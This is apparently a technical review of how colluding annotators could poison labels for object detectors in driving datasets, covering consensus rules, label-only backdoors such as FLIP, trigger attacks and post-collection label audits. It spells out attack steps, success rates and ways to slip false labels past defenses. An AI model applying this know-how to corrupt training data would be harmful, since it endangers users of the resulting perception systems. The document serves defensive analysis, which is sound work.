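When several people box the same frame, the requester first has to work out which boxes belong to the same object. For *BMD-45*, a model drew most of the boxes and gave each one an identifier. Three to nine volunteers then corrected the boxes in each image, and each consensus box is the mean of the coordinates submitted under one identifier. Boxes that volunteers added had no identifier, so Sharma and colleagues matched them by IoU.

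As described, the 0.6 threshold applies only to the added boxes. A volunteer who changed a box drawn by the model could in principle move an edge any distance. If four people left a height at 100 pixels and a fifth cut it to 20, the mean would be 84 pixels, and the object would seem 19% further away. The method was built for volunteers who make honest mistakes. A limit on how far one box may differ from the others would close this gap.

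Tschirschwitz, Benz and colleagues (2023), in *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?*, match boxes without identifiers by finding the largest group of annotators whose boxes overlap enough. The group must include at least half of the annotators. Only the area common to all of the group's boxes counts as shared, so the test gets harder to pass as the group grows. If three people draw boxes 100 pixels wide, each 10 pixels further right than the last, neighboring boxes have an IoU of 0.82, but all three together have an IoU of only 0.67.

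If no group of three passes, the method looks for pairs and tries the closest match first. Identical boxes from two colluders have an IoU of 1, which honest annotators almost never reach when they draw by hand. So if two of three annotators collude and place their box well away from the honest one, the method keeps theirs and discards the honest box.

Tschirschwitz and colleagues allow three ways to merge the matched boxes into one. Taking the area that all the boxes share lets a single annotator shrink the result as far as the matching threshold permits. Taking the area that at least one box covers prevents this shrinking but lets a single annotator enlarge the result. Averaging the boxes limits how far a single annotator can shrink or enlarge it.

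Another option is to combine the boxes by taking the median of each coordinate. If honest annotators draw a box 100 pixels high and colluders draw one 70 pixels high with the same width, the colluders' box just passes a 0.7 overlap check.

| Annotators | Colluders among them | Mean height | Median height |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 2 | 80 | 70 |
| 5 | 1 | 94 | 100 |
| 5 | 2 | 88 | 100 |
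| 5 | 3 | 82 | 70 |

Each colluder moves the mean a little, but the median doesn't move until colluders are in the majority. It then moves all the way to their value, so with two colluders out of three annotators, the median does worse than the mean. Voting on classes also fails once colluders are in the majority.

Honest annotators give different heights, so a lone colluder has some influence over the median too. If two honest annotators say 97 and 103, a colluder who says 70 brings the median to 97. The colluder can't push it below the lower honest answer, however extreme the lie. When all three annotators are honest and their errors follow a bell curve, the median is less precise than the mean, with a variance about 35% higher.

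### Weighted averages of numbers

Some requesters weight each annotator's numbers by estimated reliability, much as the Dawid-Skene model does for classes. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, attacked two rules of this type. The simpler one, called CRH, alternates between two steps until the results settle:

consensus value = Σ(wᵤ × xᵤ) / Σwᵤ

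wᵤ = log(D / Dᵤ)

Here xᵤ is worker u's answer and wᵤ is the worker's weight. Dᵤ is the sum of squared distances between the worker's answers and the consensus values, and D is the sum of Dᵤ over all workers. Workers whose answers are closer to the consensus get more weight.

Suppose three people have boxed the same objects. The two honest annotators each have a Dᵤ of 400 so far, and a careful saboteur has a Dᵤ of 100. The weights are then 0.81 for each honest annotator and 2.20 for the saboteur. If the honest annotators now give a height of 100 pixels and the saboteur gives 70, the weighted consensus is 83 pixels, while a plain mean would be 90.

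Fang and colleagues simulated attackers who choose a set of items and try to move the consensus on them as far as possible from its original value. The attackers know the rule that produces the consensus and, in the main version, everyone's answers. They must keep their own answers between the lowest and highest honest answer on each item so that they don't stand out as outliers. The attack repeatedly computes the consensus that a set of false answers would produce, then adjusts those answers to increase the shift.

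The attack also leaves alone targets it has little chance of moving. On those items the malicious workers answer much like everyone else, which raises their weight on the remaining targets. When they made up 20% of the workers, they received higher weights than the honest workers.

In one of the datasets, 38 workers rated the emotion in 700 short texts on a scale from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. With 10% malicious workers, the average squared distance from the pre-attack consensus rose to 93.69 on the 60 targeted texts. The square root of that is about 9.7 points, or 5% of the scale.

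This is still a large effect for so few accounts. At 10%, the attacker adds four workers to the 38 and places one false rating beside the ten honest ones on a typical target. In a plain average of eleven ratings, the false one would have to be about 106 points from the average of the others to shift the result by 9.7. The weight the attackers earned elsewhere probably accounts for part of the shift, but honest ratings of emotion may also vary widely enough to allow such extreme answers.

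Attackers who saw only some of the honest ratings on their targets did less damage, and the damage grew as they saw more. Fang and colleagues also tested two defenses:

- Median-of-Weighted-Average sorts the answers to an item by size, splits them into groups, takes a weighted average in each group and keeps the median of those averages.
- Maximize Influence of Estimation measures how much the consensus values would change if the requester removed a given worker, then removes the workers with the most influence.

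Both methods reduced the error. The second reduced it more, but the requester has to know that an attack is under way and how many workers are malicious. The first doesn't require this information, and it becomes less accurate gradually as the number of attackers grows. On a dataset of temperature forecasts with 30% malicious workers, the first method left an average squared error of 14.57, the square root of which is about 3.8 degrees.

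These experiments used ratings of emotion, temperature forecasts and artificial numbers rather than boxes, so applying their results to box coordinates is an inference. The weighting formula works the same way for a height in pixels, and attackers can still gain weight on one item and use it on another, but the size of the effect may differ. If honest annotators put a pedestrian's height between 96 and 104 pixels, attackers who stay in that range can move the consensus by only a few pixels. They have much more room if the requester checks only for an IoU of at least 0.7.

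The defenses would also work differently for bounding boxes. The first splits annotators into groups, but with only three or five boxes per object there is little to split, and with one annotator per group it becomes an ordinary median. The second averages a worker's influence over all the items that worker answered. In the attack as formulated, malicious workers rate only their targets, so their influence is easy to see. A box annotator who shrinks 15 cyclists among 1,000 honest boxes would have a much lower average and be harder to detect.

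### Weighted rules made for boxes

*Bayesian Detector Combination for Object Detection with Crowdsourced Annotations* (Tan, Isupova and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for estimating and correcting each annotator's errors in drawing boxes. The method trains an object detector on the combined boxes, then compares each annotator's boxes with the detector's predictions to estimate how far the annotator usually misplaces or missizes a box, and how much those errors vary. It corrects the usual error and gives more weight to annotators whose errors vary less. It then retrains the detector on the new combined boxes and repeats the process.

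This method works well against an annotator who makes every box 10% too short. If the detector's predictions are right, the method learns to multiply that annotator's box heights by 1.11, which turns 90 pixels back into 100.

The correction barely helps against an annotator who shrinks only a few chosen boxes. Suppose an annotator draws 10,000 boxes and makes 5% of them 10% too short. The average correction is then about 0.6%, so a false height of 90 becomes 90.5. If the annotator's other errors are about 3%, compared with 5% for honest colleagues, the method gives this annotator about 1.6 times an honest colleague's weight. Alongside two honest colleagues, the saboteur then has 44% of the total weight instead of a third. These figures follow from the method's formulas, and nobody has measured them in an experiment.

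Tan and colleagues tested their method on much cruder errors. Their largest simulation had 1,000 artificial annotators: 20 experts, 550 of average skill, 330 of poor skill and 100 who chose boxes and classes at random. Their method's combined labels scored 54.3 out of 100 against the true labels. Majority voting, which keeps the largest box that most annotators' boxes cover, scored 41.1. In another test, their method scored well above majority voting even when every annotator had poor skill.

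Unskilled and random annotators make different mistakes, so combining their boxes cancels much of the error. Colluders, however, would all shrink the boxes around the same cyclists in the same direction. If they supplied most of the boxes for that class, the detector would learn the shrunken size, and the method would treat honest boxes as too large. The main experiments didn't include colluders. Tschirschwitz and colleagues used labels from real experts and left out some annotators to see how much the choice of annotators matters, but that doesn't test collusion either. It is therefore unknown how well these methods would work against colluders.

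### Leaving an object out

An annotator can also skip an object entirely. Honest annotators do this often enough that a deliberate omission can pass as a mistake. For the *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022), a dataset of kitchen videos, five annotators independently outlined objects in the same 186 images, working from a list of 1,422 possible objects. For 187 of these (13%), some annotators outlined the object and others didn't. They might have missed more without the list.

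At least three of the five annotators marked each of 1,059 objects, enough to satisfy a rule that half the annotators must agree an object exists. Replacing one annotator at random with a saboteur who marks nothing would remove about 1% of those objects. Replacing two would remove about 7%, because an object would then be lost if any of the three remaining annotators had missed it. Replacing three would remove all of them, because only two annotators would be left to mark each object.

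Weighted Boxes Fusion, which Tschirschwitz and colleagues compare with their own method, keeps boxes even when only one annotator drew them. Colluders therefore can't delete an object unless everyone else misses it too, but a single account can add a pedestrian who doesn't exist. Tan and colleagues' method also keeps objects that few people marked, but gives them less influence in training. If five annotators label every image and one omits a cyclist, that cyclist counts 80% as much as one all five marked.

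Overall agreement can be high even when annotators disagree about the objects they are labeling. In a set of chest X-rays that Tschirschwitz and colleagues used, agreement between radiologists was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But fewer than a third of the images had any boxes, and on those images alone agreement was 0.29. The high overall figure came mostly from images in which nobody had found anything. Driving clips with long stretches of empty road could have the same problem.

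Omissions are also hard to notice in overall error rates. Sharma and colleagues compared the consensus boxes in *BMD-45* with expert labels and found a false-negative rate of 15.7%, even though a model had drawn boxes in advance and about five people had checked each image. If cyclists made up 1% of the objects in such a dataset, colluders who removed half of the cyclists' boxes would raise that rate by only about 0.4 percentage points.

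## How many corrupted labels does it take to harm a perception model?

The harm depends much more on which labels are false than on how many. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) changed 5,000 of the 50,000 labels in an image dataset, which lowered the trained classifier's accuracy by less than eight percentage points. In another test, 300 carefully chosen false labels made a classifier mistake 95% of specially marked trucks for deer.

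### Damage to the whole model

Both tests used CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes of equal size, from airplanes to trucks. In the first test, Jha and colleagues mislabeled some images from nine of the classes as the tenth. They chose images that resembled a certain pattern, but this probably made little difference, since mislabeling randomly chosen images did about as much damage in a similar test.

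| False labels | Share of the dataset | Accuracy on correctly labeled test images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 92.4% |
| 500 | 1% | 91.9% |
| 2,500 | 5% | 88.9% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 84.8% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 76.1% |
| 15,000 | 30% | 66.3% |
| 20,000 | 40% | 56.5% |

When 1% of labels are false, accuracy falls by half a point. Beyond 10%, each additional percentage point lowers accuracy by nearly a full point.

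False labels that all name the same class harm a model more than false labels scattered across classes. Suppose 40% of trucks are mislabeled. If the false labels are spread evenly over nine other classes, 60% of trucks are still labeled "truck" and each other class gets only about 4%. If the false labels are all "deer", that class gets 40%. Colluding annotators can deliberately choose the same false label, while careless annotators usually make more scattered mistakes.

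Object detectors also tolerate a fair amount of mislabeling. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, on part of a set of 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They pasted a small patch into some of the images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". They then measured the F1 score, which accounts for both false and missed detections, on clean test images. The newer version's score fell from 94.9 to 88–92 with 20% of the images altered, 80–86 with 30%, and 65–77 with 40%.

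The patch was meant to be a trigger, but in many cases the detectors called unpatched vehicles military trucks at least as often as patched ones. The drop in the score therefore mostly reflects mass mislabeling. The dataset is small, and the detectors had already been trained on other images, so the percentages may not apply to a large driving dataset.

A customer would notice losses of this size only with a correctly labeled test set. If the same colluders also label the test images, a model that has learned their false labels is marked correct when it repeats them.

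There is less evidence on missing and misplaced boxes. In their umbrella attack, Zhao and colleagues deleted the labels of people under umbrellas in 1.5% of the training images. Mean average precision, the standard detection score, changed by at most 0.24 points out of 100 on a clean test set. A detector can therefore be trained with that many boxes missing and score about the same, but the experiment doesn't show how it would perform if 10% or 20% of all boxes were missing at random.

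The effect of wrongly sized boxes probably depends on how training penalizes errors. Suppose 20% of pedestrian boxes are 10% too short, and nothing in the images distinguishes them from the others. A model trained to minimize squared error would learn the average height and draw boxes 2% too short. If it were trained to minimize absolute error instead, it would learn the median and draw boxes at the right height until about half the labeled boxes were too short. Real detectors use more complicated penalties, so these are only rough guides.

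### Flips within one class

Jha and colleagues also relabeled randomly chosen trucks as deer and left every other class unchanged. The fifth column assumes that the whole loss in accuracy falls on trucks. Trucks make up a tenth of the test images, so a one-point drop in overall accuracy would mean a ten-point drop in accuracy on trucks.

| Trucks relabeled as deer | Share of all trucks | Share of the dataset | Overall accuracy | Estimated loss on trucks | Marked trucks called deer |
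| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 10% | 1% | 91.7% | 7 points | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 2% | 91.0% | 14 points | 16.2% |
| 1,500 | 30% | 3% | 90.0% | 23 points | 23.0% |
| 2,500 | 50% | 5% | 87.6% | 47 points | 42.9% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 10% | 83.0% | 94 points | 94.9% |

With all 5,000 trucks relabeled, the model recognizes almost no trucks, yet its overall accuracy is still 83%. The share of trucks with false labels predicts this damage much better than the share of the whole dataset with false labels.

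The last column comes from test pictures of trucks overlaid with a faint wave pattern. The pattern was meant to trigger a simple backdoor attack, which the researchers ran for comparison with their own. But the last two columns nearly match, so the model apparently called a truck a deer about as often without the pattern as with it.

When 30% of trucks were labeled "deer", the model misclassified roughly a quarter of new trucks, even though a majority vote among the labels would still have given "truck" every time. One likely reason is that Jha and colleagues trained the model until it reproduced nearly all of its training labels, including the false ones. The model can then give the false label to a new truck that looks like a mislabeled one.

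Rare scenes are worrying because a small number of false labels can cover a large share of them. A driving dataset of 100,000 images might include 500 that show a cyclist at night. If the pattern for trucks carried over, false labels on 250 of those images would make the model misclassify nearly half of night-time cyclists. They would make up 0.25% of the dataset, and the overall test score would hardly change.

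The result may not carry over fully to a narrower group, such as cyclists at night. A cyclist at night resembles thousands of correctly labeled cyclists in daylight, which should help the model. The experiment spread false labels over all kinds of trucks, so the model had no comparable group of correctly labeled trucks to learn from. However, the attacks below show that a model can learn a false label for a narrow group of images even when similar images are labeled correctly.

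### FLIP, a backdoor made only of labels

Backdoor attacks usually need access to the images as well as the labels. The attacker adds a trigger to some training images and gives them the wrong label, so that the model learns to link the two. The main contribution of Jha and colleagues is a method called FLIP, which plants a backdoor by changing labels alone. It has three steps:

1. The attacker makes a private copy of the dataset, adds trucks with the trigger and the label "deer", and trains a model on it. This model has an ordinary backdoor. The customer never sees it, but the attacker saves its weights at many points during training.
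2. The attacker looks for labels that would push a model in the same direction when all the images are clean. Starting from saved weights θ, the attacker calculates one training step on a batch that includes the altered images, which leads to weights θ′. A second step uses the original images with adjustable labels and leads to weights φ′. The attacker then adjusts the labels to make |θ′ − φ′|² / |θ′ − θ|² smaller, and repeats this from other saved weights.
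3. The adjustable labels can be mixtures, such as 60% deer and 30% truck, but an annotator has to submit a single class. The attacker therefore scores each image by how strongly its mixture favors a wrong class over the right one, which for this example is ln(0.60/0.30) = 0.69. The images with the highest scores get the false label.

The researchers tried three triggers: black-and-white patches in all four corners, the faint wave pattern, and three recolored pixels. The table shows how often the model classified a truck with the trigger as a deer.

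| False labels | Share of the dataset | Corner patches | Wave pattern | Three pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 0.3% | 28.4% | 12.4% | 3.3% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 95.3% | 54.9% | 6.0% |
| 500 | 1% | 99.6% | 87.2% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 29.9% |

With the wave pattern, corrupting 1,500 labels chosen by FLIP succeeds 99.8% of the time, compared with 23% for the labels of 1,500 random truck images. The two attacks reduce overall accuracy by almost the same amount, so FLIP's advantage comes entirely from which images it chooses. Choosing the images that look most like the trigger succeeded only 32% of the time with 1,500 labels.

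FLIP also does some visible damage. With 1,500 corrupted labels, overall accuracy falls by 2.5 points, which would be about 25 points on trucks if the whole loss were in that class. A customer who tests each class separately would probably notice that. With 300 labels and the corner patches, overall accuracy falls by only half a point, which would be about five points on trucks.

The results vary with the model and the data. With 1,500 false labels and the wave pattern, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on a larger network of the same type and 70% on a different type of network. It succeeded 57% of the time on Tiny-ImageNet, which has more varied images. Attackers don't need to know exactly which model the customer will train. Labels designed for one network worked 98% of the time on the larger one, but 40% of the time when the customer only adjusted the last layer of a large pretrained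 model. Knowing the images matters more, and the attack steadily weakens as the attacker knows fewer of them.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the attack to test defenses against it. They used the wave pattern, 1,500 false labels and the same type of network. Averaged over three training runs, the model called 99.7% of triggered trucks deer, compared with 99.8% in the original. For this test they used the labels the original team had released, so the match confirms that those labels work. They also generated new labels for three other pairs of classes, such as dogs and cats, and reached success rates of 94% to 99%. That is better evidence that the method itself works, although a model trained on correct labels already mistakes about 6% of triggered dogs for cats.

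Dey and Islam got 32.4% with the patch trigger in a single run, compared with the published 99.9%. But they placed the patch in one corner of the image, whereas Jha and colleagues had placed it in all four so that it would survive random cropping during training. This difference may explain much of the gap. The lower result therefore doesn't refute the published figure, which is still unconfirmed.

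### Why an annotator would struggle to use FLIP

Jha and colleagues estimate that an attacker could do the calculation in just under an hour on one graphics processor. The hard part is getting false labels onto the right images. Dey and Islam found that 1,297 of the 1,500 false labels were on trucks, affecting 26% of all the trucks in the dataset.

An annotator who is the only person labeling a random 10% of the images would receive about 150 of the 1,500 chosen ones. The 150 best images gave only 12% success with the wave pattern, and a random 150 of the 1,500 would probably do no better. The annotator could rerun the selection on the 5,000 images received, but only about 500 of those would be trucks.

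Redundancy makes it even harder. If three people label each image and colluders cast 10% of the votes, they hold a majority on 2.8% of randomly assigned images, or about 42 of the 1,500. A vendor that labels the whole dataset without outside checks has neither problem, so FLIP is much more plausible as an attack by a vendor than by an ordinary annotator.

Someone also has to add the trigger to the image once the model is in use. Adding a wave pattern across the whole image would require access to the car's camera or software, and an attacker with that access may have easier ways to cause harm.

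### Triggers that are already in the picture

An attacker can avoid that last problem by choosing a trigger that occurs in ordinary scenes. In 2023, Kangjie Chen and colleagues did this for models that list everything in an image, using a combination of objects as the trigger, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light. The attacker falsifies the labels of training images that contain all three. According to Jha and colleagues, the combination can then make the model miss an object, report one that isn't there, or confuse one object with another. When each image has only one label, the attack amounts to relabeling random members of one class, as in the test with trucks.

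*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses features that are less obvious than objects. In its introductory example, every picture taken on a cloudy day gets the same false label, so the model learns to give that label whenever it is cloudy. The experiments use a more abstract feature. On CIFAR-10, the attacker calculates a weighted sum of the bottom-right 3×3 pixels of each training image, using fixed weights, and labels the 5% of images with the highest sums "frog".

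This works even though the pictures have little else in common. When test pictures naturally had the feature, a small network of the type FLIP attacked classified 89.9% of them as frogs. The attacker could also add the feature to other pictures by slightly changing the corner pixels, which worked 48.2% of the time. For a small vision transformer, the two rates were 62.7% and 39.1%. Random guessing among ten classes would give about 10% for both. A model trained on correct labels would probably classify far fewer of these pictures as frogs, since none of them shows a frog. When the attacker changed only 2% of the labels, most of the edited pictures failed to trigger the backdoor, but pictures that naturally had the feature still often triggered it.

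An annotator could calculate such a total with a short script but could not judge it by eye. Heavier cropping or distortion of the images during training might also destroy the feature. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn a false label for a small part of the data, across all classes, while its accuracy elsewhere hardly changes. This makes false labels on a rare scene seem more dangerous than the test with trucks alone suggests.

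In this attack, every training image with the feature gets the false label. The paper argues that correctly labeled images with the feature would contradict the pattern and weaken the backdoor. If so, honest annotators protect a model whenever they label some of the targeted images correctly, even if they don't know about the attack.

A newer attack in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) also changes labels on a chosen group of training images. At the time of attack, a second model generates a trigger for each image, so someone must again edit the input. The poisoning rate is a share of the images outside the target class, so a rate of 1% on CIFAR-10 would mean 450 images, or 0.9% of the training set. Such differences in counting make published rates hard to compare.

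### People under umbrellas

The attack by Zhao and colleagues comes closest to driving in this group. A person and an umbrella count as a trigger only if the top edge of the person's box lies between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and the left and right edges of the person's box lie within the umbrella's width.

The training images came from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The researchers took two pretrained versions of YOLO, trained them further on the altered labels, and tested them on nine videos filmed with a phone.

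| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Six videos with the umbrella held steadily, in varied light and at various angles and distances | The attack worked on 98.8–99.7% of frames on average |
| Three videos in which the umbrella's position changed | It worked on 95.4–98.0% of matching frames |
| Frames from the same three videos in which the positions didn't match | It went off by mistake on 0.5–3.9% of frames on average |
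| Detection score on clean photographs | Fell by at most 0.9 points |

The ranges cover both detectors and both versions of the attack, in which the detector either misses the person or mistakes them for a stop sign. In the worst video, most failures and false alarms happened when the person and umbrella were near the limits of the defined position. In that video, one detector mistook the person for a stop sign in 11% of the frames where it shouldn't have.

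The videos contain 17,100 frames, but at 60 frames per second, neighboring frames are nearly identical. The three videos with changing positions show only two people and two umbrellas. A success rate of 98% therefore means the attack worked almost continuously in a few scenes. It is much weaker evidence of how often the attack would work on strangers in the rain, filmed from a moving car.

The detectors also seem to need a fairly wide view of the scene to respond to the trigger. YOLO predicts objects on several grids, from coarse to fine. In the examples the researchers examined, a coarser grid responded to the trigger and the finest one didn't, probably because its cells cover too little of the picture to include both the person and the umbrella. Detectors tend to rely on the finest grid for small objects, so distant pedestrians may be less affected, although the attack still worked in a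 video with distances of up to 17 m.

Annotators can't add images, so this attack can only use scenes already in the dataset, and it needs them in more than 0.9% of the training images. A fleet that records mostly in dry weather may not have that many images of people under umbrellas. The attacker would then have to find a more common combination, such as a person standing beside a parked car. That combination would be easier to poison but would also appear more often in ordinary tests.

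In practice, honest annotators would label some of the people under umbrellas correctly. The test behind the 0.9% figure probably doesn't measure how much this helps, because the researchers describe changing the number of images that contain the trigger rather than leaving the remaining ones in the dataset with correct labels.

### Attacks that also need the images

Shahzad and colleagues tested their attack, ShrinkBox, on KITTI, so its results do come from driving data. The attacker wants a car to seem five meters further away than it is. The researchers first fitted a formula that converts the height of a car's box into a distance:

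d = k/h + c

Here d is the distance, h is the height of the box, and k and c are constants estimated from the data. The attacker adds five meters to d and solves for the new height, then shrinks the width by the same percentage. If c is zero, a car at 20 m gets a box 20% shorter, and a car at 50 m gets one 9% shorter. The IoU with the correct box is 0.64 for the nearer car and 0.83 for the farther one. A requester who accepts boxes with an IoU of at least 0.7 would reject the false box on the nearer car but accept the one on the farther car.

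The training set has 35,450 labeled objects, of which 14,800 are cars that met the researchers' conditions for the attack. When the boxes around 4% of these cars, or 592, were shrunk, the attack succeeded 96.4% of the time on YOLOv9m, a medium-sized detector. Larger models were easier to attack. With 1% of the eligible boxes, or 148, the attack succeeded 87% of the time on a medium-sized YOLOv10 and 31% on the smallest version.

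The researchers defined success fairly generously. They considered only detections that overlapped the false box well, and counted the attack as successful if the detected box's height was closer to the false height than to the true one. The effect on distance is easier to interpret. Whenever the success rate was at least 95%, the average distance error on attacked cars rose from around 1.7 m to about 5 m. The largest error, 5.5 m, came from a model trained with half of the eligible boxes shrunk.

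But an annotator couldn't carry out this attack. For every box they shrank, the researchers pasted a conspicuous Pokéball picture onto the car in the training image. The detector learns to draw small boxes around cars with that picture and normal boxes around the others. Without the picture, nothing would distinguish the cars that should get small boxes. The attacker needs to have write access to the images or put stickers on real cars before the recording vehicle drives past.

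Clean-label attacks, which alter images but leave every label correct, can work with very few examples. In *Checkerboard* (2026), faint changes to 20 CIFAR-10 images, 0.04% of the dataset, gave success rates of up to 95.7%. A dirty-label attack uses false labels, usually together with altered images. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also describes dirty-label attacks on segmentation masks, where the attacker relabels only the pixels that belong to an object.

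The table sorts the attacks by what the attacker has to control.

| Attack | Changes to the training data | Needed when the model is in use | Tested on | Best result cited above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random flips in one class | Labels of any images in the class | Nothing | Small images | Model misses nearly all trucks, with 10% of labels false |
| FLIP (Jha and colleagues) | Labels of particular images | A pattern added to the picture | Small images | 99.9%, with 3% of labels false |
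| Pixel feature (*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*) | Labels of all images with the feature | Nothing, or a small edit | Small images | 90% without an edit, 48% with one, for 5% of labels |
| Person under umbrella (Zhao and colleagues) | Labels of people under umbrellas | A person with an umbrella | Everyday photographs and phone videos | Over 99%, with labels changed in 1.5% of images |
| Patch and class labels (Liezenga and colleagues) | Labels and images | A patch in the scene | Military and civilian vehicles | 52%, with 40% of images altered |
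| ShrinkBox (Shahzad and colleagues) | Boxes and images | A patch on the car | Driving data | 96.4%, with 4% of eligible boxes shrunk |
| *Checkerboard* | Images only | A pattern added to the picture | Small images | 95.7%, with 0.04% of images altered |

An annotator can attempt only the first four attacks in the table, and all but random flips in one class require access to particular images. None of the four was tested on driving data. ShrinkBox is the only attack in the table that was, and it requires altered images.

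An annotator might get around that by shrinking boxes only on cars with a natural feature such as a roof rack. The detector could then learn the roof rack as the trigger, much as it learned the umbrella. Neither Zhao et al. nor Shahzad et al. tested this combination.

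## Can corrupted labels or colluding annotators be found after collection?

Label audits can find many false labels after collection, and against some attacks they find nearly all. They work best when they rely on something the annotators couldn't influence, such as a second sensor or a model trained without their labels. Finding the people responsible is harder and requires a record of who gave each label.

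### Two ways to check a label

One kind of audit compares an image's label with the labels of similar images. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and similar images get similar features. For each image, the audit finds the 20 images with the closest features and calculates the fraction that have a different label. If an image labeled "deer" has 19 neighbors labeled "truck", it scores 0.95 and its label is probably false. A variant averages the features of all images in a class into a prototype, then checks whether an image is closer to another class's prototype than to its own.

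The other kind uses a model's predictions. Confident Learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021, splits the dataset into parts, trains a classifier on all but one, and predicts the labels of the part left out. It repeats this for each part, so every image gets a prediction from a model that didn't train on it. Each class's threshold is the average probability the model assigns to that class on images with that label. Suppose this average is 85% for "pedestrian". If the model assigns a 90% probability to "pedestrian" for an image labeled "cyclist", the method flags the image as a probable error.

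Both methods assume that most comparable labels are right. In an earlier example, colluders corrupted 40 of the 50 frames of cyclists at night. If the closest neighbors of these frames are other frames from the same 50, a false label disagrees with about a fifth of its neighbors and a correct one with about four fifths. The audit would then flag the ten correct labels. Honestly labeled frames of daytime cyclists among the neighbors would help.

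### Why a model trained on false labels can't check them

Many backdoor defenses use the features of a model trained on the suspect dataset to look for false labels. But training has already adjusted those features to fit the labels. A model that learns to classify certain dog pictures as cats gives them features like those of cat pictures, so their nearest neighbors are cat pictures and the false labels look right.

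Dey and Islam measured this effect on FLIP, the label-only backdoor attack, with 3% of CIFAR-10 labels changed. They ran the same neighbor test on the same labels and changed only the source of the features. The scores below give the chance that a random false label looks more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect test would score 1.

| Source of the features | Score when the attack targets dogs and cats |
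| --- | --- |
| Model trained on the corrupted labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image model that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| Same type of model as in the first row, trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

The last row is a control, since someone who had the correct labels wouldn't need an audit. It shows that this type of model can produce excellent features for the test, and that training on the false labels spoils them.

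A check that takes less computation ranks images by how poorly the trained model fits their labels. It scored 0.757 on the same attack. To catch 90% of the false labels this way, a requester would have to delete 29,393 correctly labeled images, more than half the dataset. With the prototype test on DINOv2 features, the requester would have to delete 2,082.

Outside features help only tests that compare an image with its label. Activation clustering, an older method, splits each class into two groups and looks for an unusual one. Its score fell from 0.903 on the corrupted model's features to 0.122 on DINOv2's. The grouping it looks for forms when a model has learned the trigger, and DINOv2 has not learned it.

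### How much protection deletion buys

Jha and colleagues recommend SPECTRE as a defense against FLIP. It uses the corrupted model's features to find statistically unusual images within each class, and deletes a fixed share of them. Dey and Islam compared it with the prototype test on DINOv2 features. After each defense, they trained a new model on the remaining images. The table gives averages over three training runs.

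| Attack | Defense | Images deleted | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trucks as deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks as deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 (20%) | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Trucks as deer | Prototype test | 2,981 (6%) | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs as cats | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs as cats | SPECTRE | 10,000 (20%) | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dogs as cats | Prototype test | 2,728 (5%) | 91.9% | 24.3% |

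SPECTRE stops the attack on trucks, and the result is close to the one Jha and colleagues published, so the comparison looks fair. But SPECTRE deleted 20% of every class to remove only 1,500 false labels, partly because it has no information about which class contains them. When Dey and Islam supplied the class, SPECTRE was roughly as efficient as the prototype test on dogs. A requester worried mainly about one class could use it that way.

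The prototype test only partly stopped the attack on the three harder pairs. The attack still succeeded about 24% of the time for dogs as cats and cats as dogs, and 25% for cars as trucks. About 6 points of the dogs-as-cats rate are ordinary confusion.

Trucks and deer are easy to tell apart, so a truck labeled "deer" stands out among its neighbors. For each pair of classes, Dey and Islam counted the images an attacker could relabel where at least half of the image's neighbors already had the new label. There were none for trucks relabeled as deer, 72 for cars as trucks, 82 for cats as dogs and 265 for dogs as cats. The attack disappeared only where the count was zero, and it was no stronger at 265 than at 72. This evidence is thin because Dey and Islam trained models for only one of the 29 pairs, out of 90, with a count of zero. Pedestrians and cyclists are probably more like cats and dogs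 than like trucks and deer.

### Better detection, worse model

Dey and Islam also tested Confident Learning on the DINOv2 features, removing as many images as the prototype test did. When dogs were labeled as cats, Confident Learning had a slightly better detection score (0.959 against 0.951), but the attack succeeded 67.3% of the time against the model trained on the remaining images, compared with 25.7% after the prototype test. Confident Learning also had the better detection score when cars were labeled as trucks, though it ranked fewer false labels near the top of its list.

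This can happen because the detection score covers the whole list of images, most of which nobody would delete. Protection depends on how many false labels are near the top. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, the prototype test scored 0.727 for dogs and Confident Learning scored 0.353.

Dey and Islam conclude that defenders should judge an audit by how the retrained model performs. A requester who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success directly, but could plant known false labels in a copy of the dataset, run the audit, and test a model trained on the audited copy.

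### An attacker who knows the audit

Dey and Islam then gave a simulated attacker the DINOv2 features and the defender's scoring program. The attacker changed a label only if the change would not look suspicious. When dogs were mislabeled as cats, the prototype test, which had performed best until then, caught 1.4% of the false labels, while the cruder neighbor test caught 58.5%. At the same level of caution, the attacker could hide 579 false labels from the prototype test but only 5 from the neighbor test.

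In this experiment, evading the prototype test also weakened the attack. When the defender used the test to delete 5% of the data, the hidden attack succeeded 24% of the time, about as often as the ordinary attack after the same test. Deletion had lowered the hidden attack's success rate by only 4 or 5 points, so even with no defense it would have stayed below 30%, compared with 95% for the ordinary attack.

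Neither switching to a test the attacker hadn't prepared for nor catching more false labels made a clear difference. One defense caught 28% of the false labels and another caught 45%, but attack success against the resulting models differed by about two points.

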